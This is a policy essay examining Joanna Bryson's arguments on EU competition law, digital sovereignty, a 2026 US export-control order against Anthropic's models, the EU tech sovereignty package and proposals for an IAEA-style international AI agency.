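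This would probably suit some stable services, such as cloud storage, better than frontier AI, where products and costs change every few months. It would also demand a lot from regulators. If merging companies can swamp the Commission with reports during a six-month review, a company under permanent price regulation would have many more chances to do so.

The Commission's leaders want more European companies to grow very large. The Commission adopted new merger guidelines on 7 December 2026, which apply from January 2027. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) quotes the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, saying that European companies need scale "to become global champions". The guidelines explain when a merger that increases scale can help competition, and give companies more room to argue that a deal will lead to innovation later.

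The reform is more modest than the talk of European champions suggests. Under the April draft, the Commission can still block a deal that significantly impedes competition, according to Institut Montaigne's *Europe's New Merger Playbook*. El Español's *Bruselas relaja el control de fusiones para crear 'campeones europeos'* (2026) reports that Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, warned that the reform was no "blank cheque" for oligopolies or monopolies. The guidelines also cover killer acquisitions for the first time, which should please Bryson. But they leave more room for arguments about future benefits, which will create more work for economic consultancies. *Somewhere Over the Rainbow*, an essay on the draft, acknowledges that such benefits are hard to measure in advance.

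Bryson's historical argument applies to European champions as much as to American ones, since a domestic company can also capture a government. According to European Business Magazine, France and Germany have tended to favour champions, while Ireland and the Nordic countries fear that the largest economies would benefit at their expense. The magazine also reports that most economists in an IGM Forum poll opposed relaxing merger control to create champions. Europe could still decide that a domestic giant is less dangerous than dependence on a foreign one. But mergers between existing European companies are unlikely to produce a rival to Google, because none of them runs a comparable business.

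The economist Cecilia Rikap, of University College London, raises a more basic problem for Bryson's preference for small companies. In Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), Rikap argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control much of the economy without owning it. Their clouds work like supermarkets, where other companies rent computing power, software, data and AI models. Customers can use the software while connected but never get the code. Even Netflix depends on services it didn't write. The three also invest in start-ups and co-produce around 90% of their research with outside organisations. Rikap excludes Nvidia, the world's largest company by market value, because its power is concentrated in chip design.

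If Rikap is right, a Europe full of small AI companies could still depend on three American suppliers, so the number of companies would be a poor measure of competition. Ordinary competition law or utility-style rules seem able to address some of this power. The Financial Times' *Cloud computing is too important to be left to the Big Three* lists discriminatory prices, excessive fees for moving data and technical barriers to switching providers. Rikap wants the EU to go further and build a truly public cloud, but admits in *Enclosing the internet* that Europe will probably never catch up with the leading providers.

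## European digital sovereignty and regulation across borders

People often mix up two meanings of "digital sovereignty". One is the ability of a country or bloc to set rules for the technology it depends on and make foreign suppliers follow them. The other also requires the ability to do without those suppliers. If Rikap is right that Europe will probably never catch up with the leading cloud providers, Europe can still have the first kind of sovereignty, but not the second.

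Bryson's earlier work mostly argues for the first kind. Events in June 2026 showed how much that kind leaves out.

### Making foreign companies follow European rules

In *Human Experience and AI Regulation*, Bryson compares personal data to national airspace. New weapons made it essential for countries to defend their airspace, and Bryson thinks AI has made it essential for them to defend personal data. Foreign companies and governments that know enough about people may be able to influence their behavior, so privacy is partly a security matter.

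The comparison explains why data needs protection better than it explains how to protect it. A country patrols its airspace with its own radar and aircraft, but the EU protects data mainly by threatening to fine companies whose services Europeans use every day, so it depends on those companies wanting to stay in the European market.

Bryson cites the GDPR as evidence that technology companies do care about access to the European market. Microsoft and Google tried to disrupt the law before it was finished, and threatened to withdraw their services from the EU. They eventually complied, "at least approximately", to keep their access to 450 million fairly wealthy people in the EEA. This is good evidence that the threat to leave was a bluff, but weaker evidence that the law changed what the companies do with data, because approximate compliance could mean many things.

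In Gulan's *Your Strength Is Your Aggregate GDP × Your Motivation to Stay Unified*, an interview, Bryson turns this into a rough formula:

strength = aggregate GDP × motivation to stay unified

Nobody could calculate the second term, but because the terms are multiplied, a rich bloc whose members won't act together has no strength. Bryson says the "real" Brussels effect is that countries with a long history of "blowing each other to bits" harmonised their laws until they could negotiate as one. The EU is strong on the first term, although it has less than 6% of the world's people. The formula isn't specific to Europe, which fits Bryson and Malikova's point that other large markets could set rules in the same way.

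The EU's unity is probably in more doubt at the moment. *The sovereignty paradox*, a commentator's blog post on net.wars, describes how the Commission's "Digital Omnibus", a plan to simplify digital law, threatens to undo parts of Europe's data protection. The EU may itself weaken the GDPR, a law that technology companies tried and failed to stop.

Bryson says the EU, with its limited staff, could never play "cops and robbers" with every part of a large AI business. Under the DSA, companies must assess the risks of their own services, and officials check those assessments. Under the DMA, the EU can tighten enforcement against companies that behave badly, eventually to the point of breaking them up, and relax it for those that show they comply. The AI Act treats software as a product, so companies have to match the best practice in their own sector, and the standard rises as practice improves.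 Bryson sometimes suspects that the AI Act was a decoy to keep lobbyists busy while the DSA and DMA passed.

Bryson uses the term "Brussels effect" more narrowly than is usual. The legal scholar Anu Bradford popularised it to describe how EU rules spread abroad. A company that must meet EU standards often finds it cheaper to apply them everywhere than to run a separate European version, and other governments then copy the rules. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Bradford has shown this for competition policy, environmental standards, health and safety, data protection and online hate speech.

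*Transnational Digital Governance and Its Impact on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 handbook chapter that Bryson co-wrote with Dempsey, McBride and others, calls the EU's approach arguably the most successful AI regulation so far. It says the approach works locally and has a much broader global impact. The AI Act was still a draft at the time, so this was partly a prediction.

In a 2022 analysis, Brookings predicted that the AI Act would have only a limited Brussels effect, and cited a warning that Europe could lose its lead in digital governance as other countries built up their own regulators. Almada and Radu expect the act to spread, but with a side effect that undermines the EU's aim of exporting its values. Software companies can also fairly easily offer Europeans a different version, or launch later in Europe than elsewhere. Even then, the EU can still govern its own market, which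 is all that the first kind of sovereignty requires.

Bryson also answers people who ask why a region with no leading AI companies should regulate AI at all. One argument is that Europe is competent in AI, but this relies on the patent and market data, which are now outdated. A better argument is that international agreements require every state to defend the fundamental rights of everyone within its borders, and it can't do that without governing the technology they use. This argument would be enough on its own, since a state can regulate technology it doesn't make, just as a country that imports all its cars can still set standards for their brakes.

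### When a government forbids the sale

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were then its newest models. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules that limit which foreigners can obtain a technology. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone in response. The government didn't publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

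The controls lasted less than three weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government lifted them on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious use. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

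In the fight over the GDPR, Google and Microsoft could either obey the EU or lose its customers, and keeping the customers was worth more to them than avoiding the rules. Anthropic had no such choice, because its own government had forbidden the sale. The reported conditions for lifting the order were all promises to Washington, and none concerned Europeans. *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open* (Ballesteros and Lundblad, 2026) also concludes that being a big customer gives Europe leverage over companies that want to keep its business, but less over a government acting on security grounds.

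The episode is better evidence of Washington's power than of its intentions towards Europe. Ballesteros and Lundblad cite reporting that the ban on foreigners was a fast legal way to force a general pause, and Americans lost access as well. But some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch", and a hospital or bank that is cut off has much the same problem whether or not the government meant to target Europe.

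In the interview with Gulan, published before the controls, Bryson said everyone should be "terrified" that a government might be able to shut off their devices or stop the upgrades for them. Bryson also called enforcement of EU law an "enormous problem", particularly under Donald Trump.

By September Bryson was treating dependence as a separate topic. Max Planck Law's *How and Why Maintain Human Agency and Digital Sovereignty*, the announcement of her talk on 25 September 2026, says that the careless use of AI has "corroded quality and created power-transferring dependencies". The talk applied this to the sovereignty of individuals, nations and continents. The phrase fits the June controls well, since Europeans who had built their work around Fable 5 had handed some control over that work to Anthropic, and through Anthropic to Washington. It is also a step towards the second kind of sovereignty,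 because no European rule would have kept the model running.

### The Technological Sovereignty Package

The Commission had already presented a tech sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the order. It contained two proposed laws, on chips and on cloud computing and AI, and two strategies, on open-source software and on energy. In the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), von der Leyen said Europe couldn't risk depending on others for the technology that keeps its hospitals running and its energy grids stable.

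*EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that American companies control more than 70% of the EU's cloud market and that the EU spends €264 billion a year, mostly on American proprietary IT. The EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors, although an earlier law aimed for 20% by 2030.

The Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services for public authorities into four levels. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, an analysis from a London defence think tank, describes them roughly like this:

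| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The provider keeps data in Europe |
| 2 | Auditors check for foreign control, and the provider limits its effects |
| 3 | No foreign control, and requirements for EU personnel |
| 4 | Full European development and control |

Every public body would have to use at least level 1. The Commission estimates that only 1% of public services are sensitive enough to need level 4, so the proposal leaves most of the market open to American companies. The Commission could also designate friendly countries, whose providers could then qualify for levels up to 3.

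The cloud rules are a much smaller step towards independence than the word "sovereignty" suggests, and they wouldn't have solved the problem that arose in June. A ministry could store all its files on a level 4 cloud and still lose Fable 5, because Anthropic runs the model and the US government can order the company to stop. The rules protect data and basic services, which are probably more important to a government than the newest chatbot, but they don't guarantee access to the best AI.

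They may even reduce it. RUSI expects critics to argue that the strictest levels will keep European armed forces from using the most advanced services. Supporters can reply that a less capable system is better than one they can't trust. Member states would decide how sensitive each use is, and their record is mixed. The Netherlands blocked an American takeover of Solvinity, the company behind its digital identity system, while France's domestic intelligence agency extended its contract with the American company Palantir in December 2025.

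The other difficulty is funding the plans, which the Commission estimates will take €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres and €100 billion for cloud and AI. It hopes private investors will supply most of this. The European Parliament debated the package on 16 June, four days after the order to Anthropic, according to AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. The Parliament and the member states still had to agree to the two laws.

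### Whether Europe needs its own frontier models

*Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario that a group of AI researchers published in June, argues that if Washington can cut off the best AI models, Europe should build some of its own. Hendrix (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Problem, from Brussels to Bengaluru*, summarises it as a warning that Europe risks economic and political irrelevance if it doesn't compete at the frontier. The scenario set an American cut-off in 2029, but the real one came within days of publication. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, wrote in Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026) that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires". Laurent Alexandre used almost the same image in 2020, although Lagodinsky proposes a smart strategy of cooperation.

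Others think a race to catch up would waste money. *Digital sovereignty is not achieved by copying existing data-hungry and polarising platform models*, an interview from the German Green foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, argues that Europe should build specialised AI for industry, healthcare, transport and energy, and support open-source technology. In *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty*, Ballesteros, Laux and Lundblad (2026) want public money to go to fields where nobody has won yet, such as scientific AI, quantum technology and fusion. They also propose a "virtual export restriction", which would require research teams seeking funding to show how their systems would work if they lost access to a key foreign model or chip. They cite DeepSeek as a company that innovated under tight limits on computing power, but admit that restrictions often just leave people with worse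 substitutes.

The June episode supports both sides a little. It showed that a cut-off can happen, and specialised European AI offers little protection if it is built on an American model. But the order covered only two models and lasted 18 days. Most European users could have switched to an older model, or to an open one they had already downloaded, which no government can switch off. However, the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, so a European government might not want to rely on them either.

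A European frontier model would clearly be useful insurance, but it may not be worth tens of billions of euros a year when cheaper insurance exists. Ballesteros and Lundblad suggest that public contracts should include guaranteed access, the right to move to another supplier, fallback access to essential assets, and penalties if a service disappears. Penalties probably wouldn't help against an export ban, since a supplier can usually plead that its government forced it to stop. Being ready to run a second model would help more. They also note that the United States depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and European business software. That gives Europe some leverage over Washington, though threatening to use it would be far more drastic than fining Google.

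### An atomic energy agency for AI

A bloc can govern its own market alone, but it needs international agreements to stop other governments from cutting off supply or misusing AI abroad. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson argue that existing international bodies are too weak and too divided to provide such agreements, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the best model for a replacement.

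Their main example of weakness is the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). Canada and France proposed it as an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and GPAI launched in June 2020. The first Trump administration was sceptical and demanded that its work be limited. Clause 2.7 of GPAI's terms commits it to applying AI principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and excludes national defence.

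People first understood this to mean that GPAI couldn't make binding rules as the EU does. But for at least three years GPAI's steering committee read the clause more strictly and didn't let the experts study AI governance at all. This astonished observers at the UN, who had thought governance was the point of GPAI. The wording doesn't seem to require such a strict reading, so the committee shares the blame with Washington.

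GPAI also used its experts badly. Most had no contact with the governments that nominated them. They chose their own projects, volunteered their time and mainly produced reports. At the 2022 meeting in Tokyo, the member governments spent an inordinate amount of time trying unsuccessfully to persuade one member to let another country join. Bryson saw much of this as an expert nominated by Germany, which makes the account well informed but one-sided. Many of the conversations behind it were confidential.

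People also disagreed about whom GPAI was meant to restrain. Politico reported at the launch that the aim was to address China's rise in AI, and Lynn Parker, then a senior White House technology official, called GPAI "a good counter to China". At least a few of the experts thought the real target was corporations, because governments knew too little about technology and companies weren't taking them seriously. Backovsky and Bryson add that a group modelled on the G20, which includes China, would have been better suited to addressing China's rise than one that grew out of the G7. India, a hard-won founding member of GPAI, also belonged to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which Russia and China lead.

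Parker's statement is better evidence of what Washington wanted than the experts' impressions are. The members could easily have had different aims, but GPAI was poorly suited to either one. Because it was banned from developing norms, it had little to use against Google and little to offer countries deciding between Western and Chinese rules.

### Why the IAEA, and why critics disagree

Backovsky and Bryson admire the IAEA for a combination of strengths that no AI body has. It has its own scientists and laboratories, and can audit both public and private sites. It helps countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and energy, and checks that they don't misuse it. Its secretariat is independent enough to contradict its most powerful member. In 2003, while the United States was arguing for war, the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors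 had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq.

They also draw a lesson from the order of events:

1. In 1946 the UN set up an atomic energy commission, which failed when the Soviet Union vetoed the American plan for controls.
2. The IAEA followed in 1957, during the Cold War.
3. China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, and alarm about the spread of weapons helped produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.
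4. When the treaty took effect in 1970, the IAEA had already had more than a decade to build up its expertise and was ready to enforce it.

So they want governments to create an AI agency now, before agreeing on a treaty for it to enforce. Governments could strengthen GPAI or build a new agency on top of several weak organisations. The IPCC began that way in 1988, three years after the Reagan administration rejected the idea.

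Critics object that nuclear governance was slow and mostly reacted to crises. Backovsky and Bryson largely agree, and say that AI can't wait 12 years, but they don't think learning from mistakes is a bad outcome. Critics also argue that American efforts to contain nuclear technology did more than cooperation did. Backovsky and Bryson reply that neither American leadership nor the IAEA could have succeeded without the other. That is plausible, but it also means the agency wouldn't work without a willing United States.

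Critics also say that the routes to disaster are fairly clear for nuclear technology but uncertain for AI, and that software spreads more easily than uranium. Backovsky and Bryson think these differences matter less than the structure of the agency. They also point out that AI physically depends on chips, electricity and data centres, and that American controls on chip exports already resemble controls on nuclear equipment.

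This reply works for the training of large models but not for their spread after release. Inspectors could probably find and monitor the huge data centres where companies train frontier models. But nobody can count the copies of an open model after its release the way an inspector can account for every kilogram of plutonium at a site. An IAEA for AI would therefore need to do most of its work before release.

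The nuclear model fits awkwardly with Bryson's other work in one respect. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries keep nuclear weapons and the rest agree to forgo them, so a close copy for AI could make the division between the United States, China and everyone else permanent. Backovsky and Bryson instead want the United States to lead without monopolising, and to work with the EU and possibly China.

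Bryson first used the nuclear comparison in a 2021 blog post, to make a simpler point. She argued that "AI for good" projects don't remove the need to regulate harmful AI, just as clean electricity from nuclear plants doesn't remove the need for governments to control nuclear weapons. The same applies to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), whose experts were initially told that their main job was to produce attractive public goods.

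### Whether American leadership is still an option

In July 2024 GPAI's members merged it with the AI work of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The new partnership kept the GPAI name and had 44 members. This reduced the number of competing bodies, but the OECD mostly writes recommendations and can't inspect companies. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue between governments. The panel resembles the IPCC-style body that GPAI was supposed to be, and it assesses evidence without setting rules. As of late 2026, no international body can inspect AI developers as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites.

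The United States has not provided the leadership that Backovsky and Bryson hoped for. They considered its return to UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, an early sign of progress, but in 2025 the US government announced that it would leave again at the end of 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

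American officials have accepted part of the nuclear comparison. Sobhan reports that on the day the controls on Anthropic ended, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. But the government responded by controlling exports on its own. It does lead one international effort aimed at China, Pax Silica, which coordinates policy on chips, critical minerals and export controls. Pax Silica is much closer to the alliance in the AI cold war argument than to an independent agency. The EU signalled its intention to join in the same week that it presented its sovereignty package.

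Bryson still seeks cooperation with Washington, and wrote *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary* (2026) to help the United States, the EU and other NATO members and partners work together on military AI. The chapter, published in a NATO series, began as a talk in May 2025. According to Hertie School (2026), Bryson reviews the regulatory strengths of the US military and of the EU, discusses recent apparent failures, and concludes that humans must make and protect the ethical rules for AI in international security. The chapter covers some of the military issues missing from the 2021 paper.

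In a summary of the chapter, Bryson also warns that it is blunt about how to work with the "electoral autocracies" inside NATO, of which she counts at least two. These countries hold elections, but not ones free and fair enough to make them democracies. She doesn't name them, but the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that classifies political systems, has put both Türkiye and Hungary in this category. Her wording suggests that she no longer treats NATO as an alliance made up only of democracies, and wants cooperation that doesn't require all its members to be democratic.

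That is a reasonable way to handle military AI, where allies have to use compatible systems whether or not they trust each other's governments. But cooperation is getting harder even there. The German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* describes European governments reconsidering the benefits of cooperation because American foreign policy has become volatile. The GLOBSEC US Foundation worries most about an unmanaged split between NATO and the EU that would leave allies less ready for a crisis.

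Relying on American leadership for a global agency looks much less realistic than it did in 2023. Bryson's formula offers an alternative, since a coalition without the United States could still have a large share of the world's GDP. The coalition could start training inspectors and agreeing on standards now, and make access to its markets depend on inspections. But most leading developers are American, so the US government could forbid them to let the inspectors in, as it forbade Anthropic to sell.
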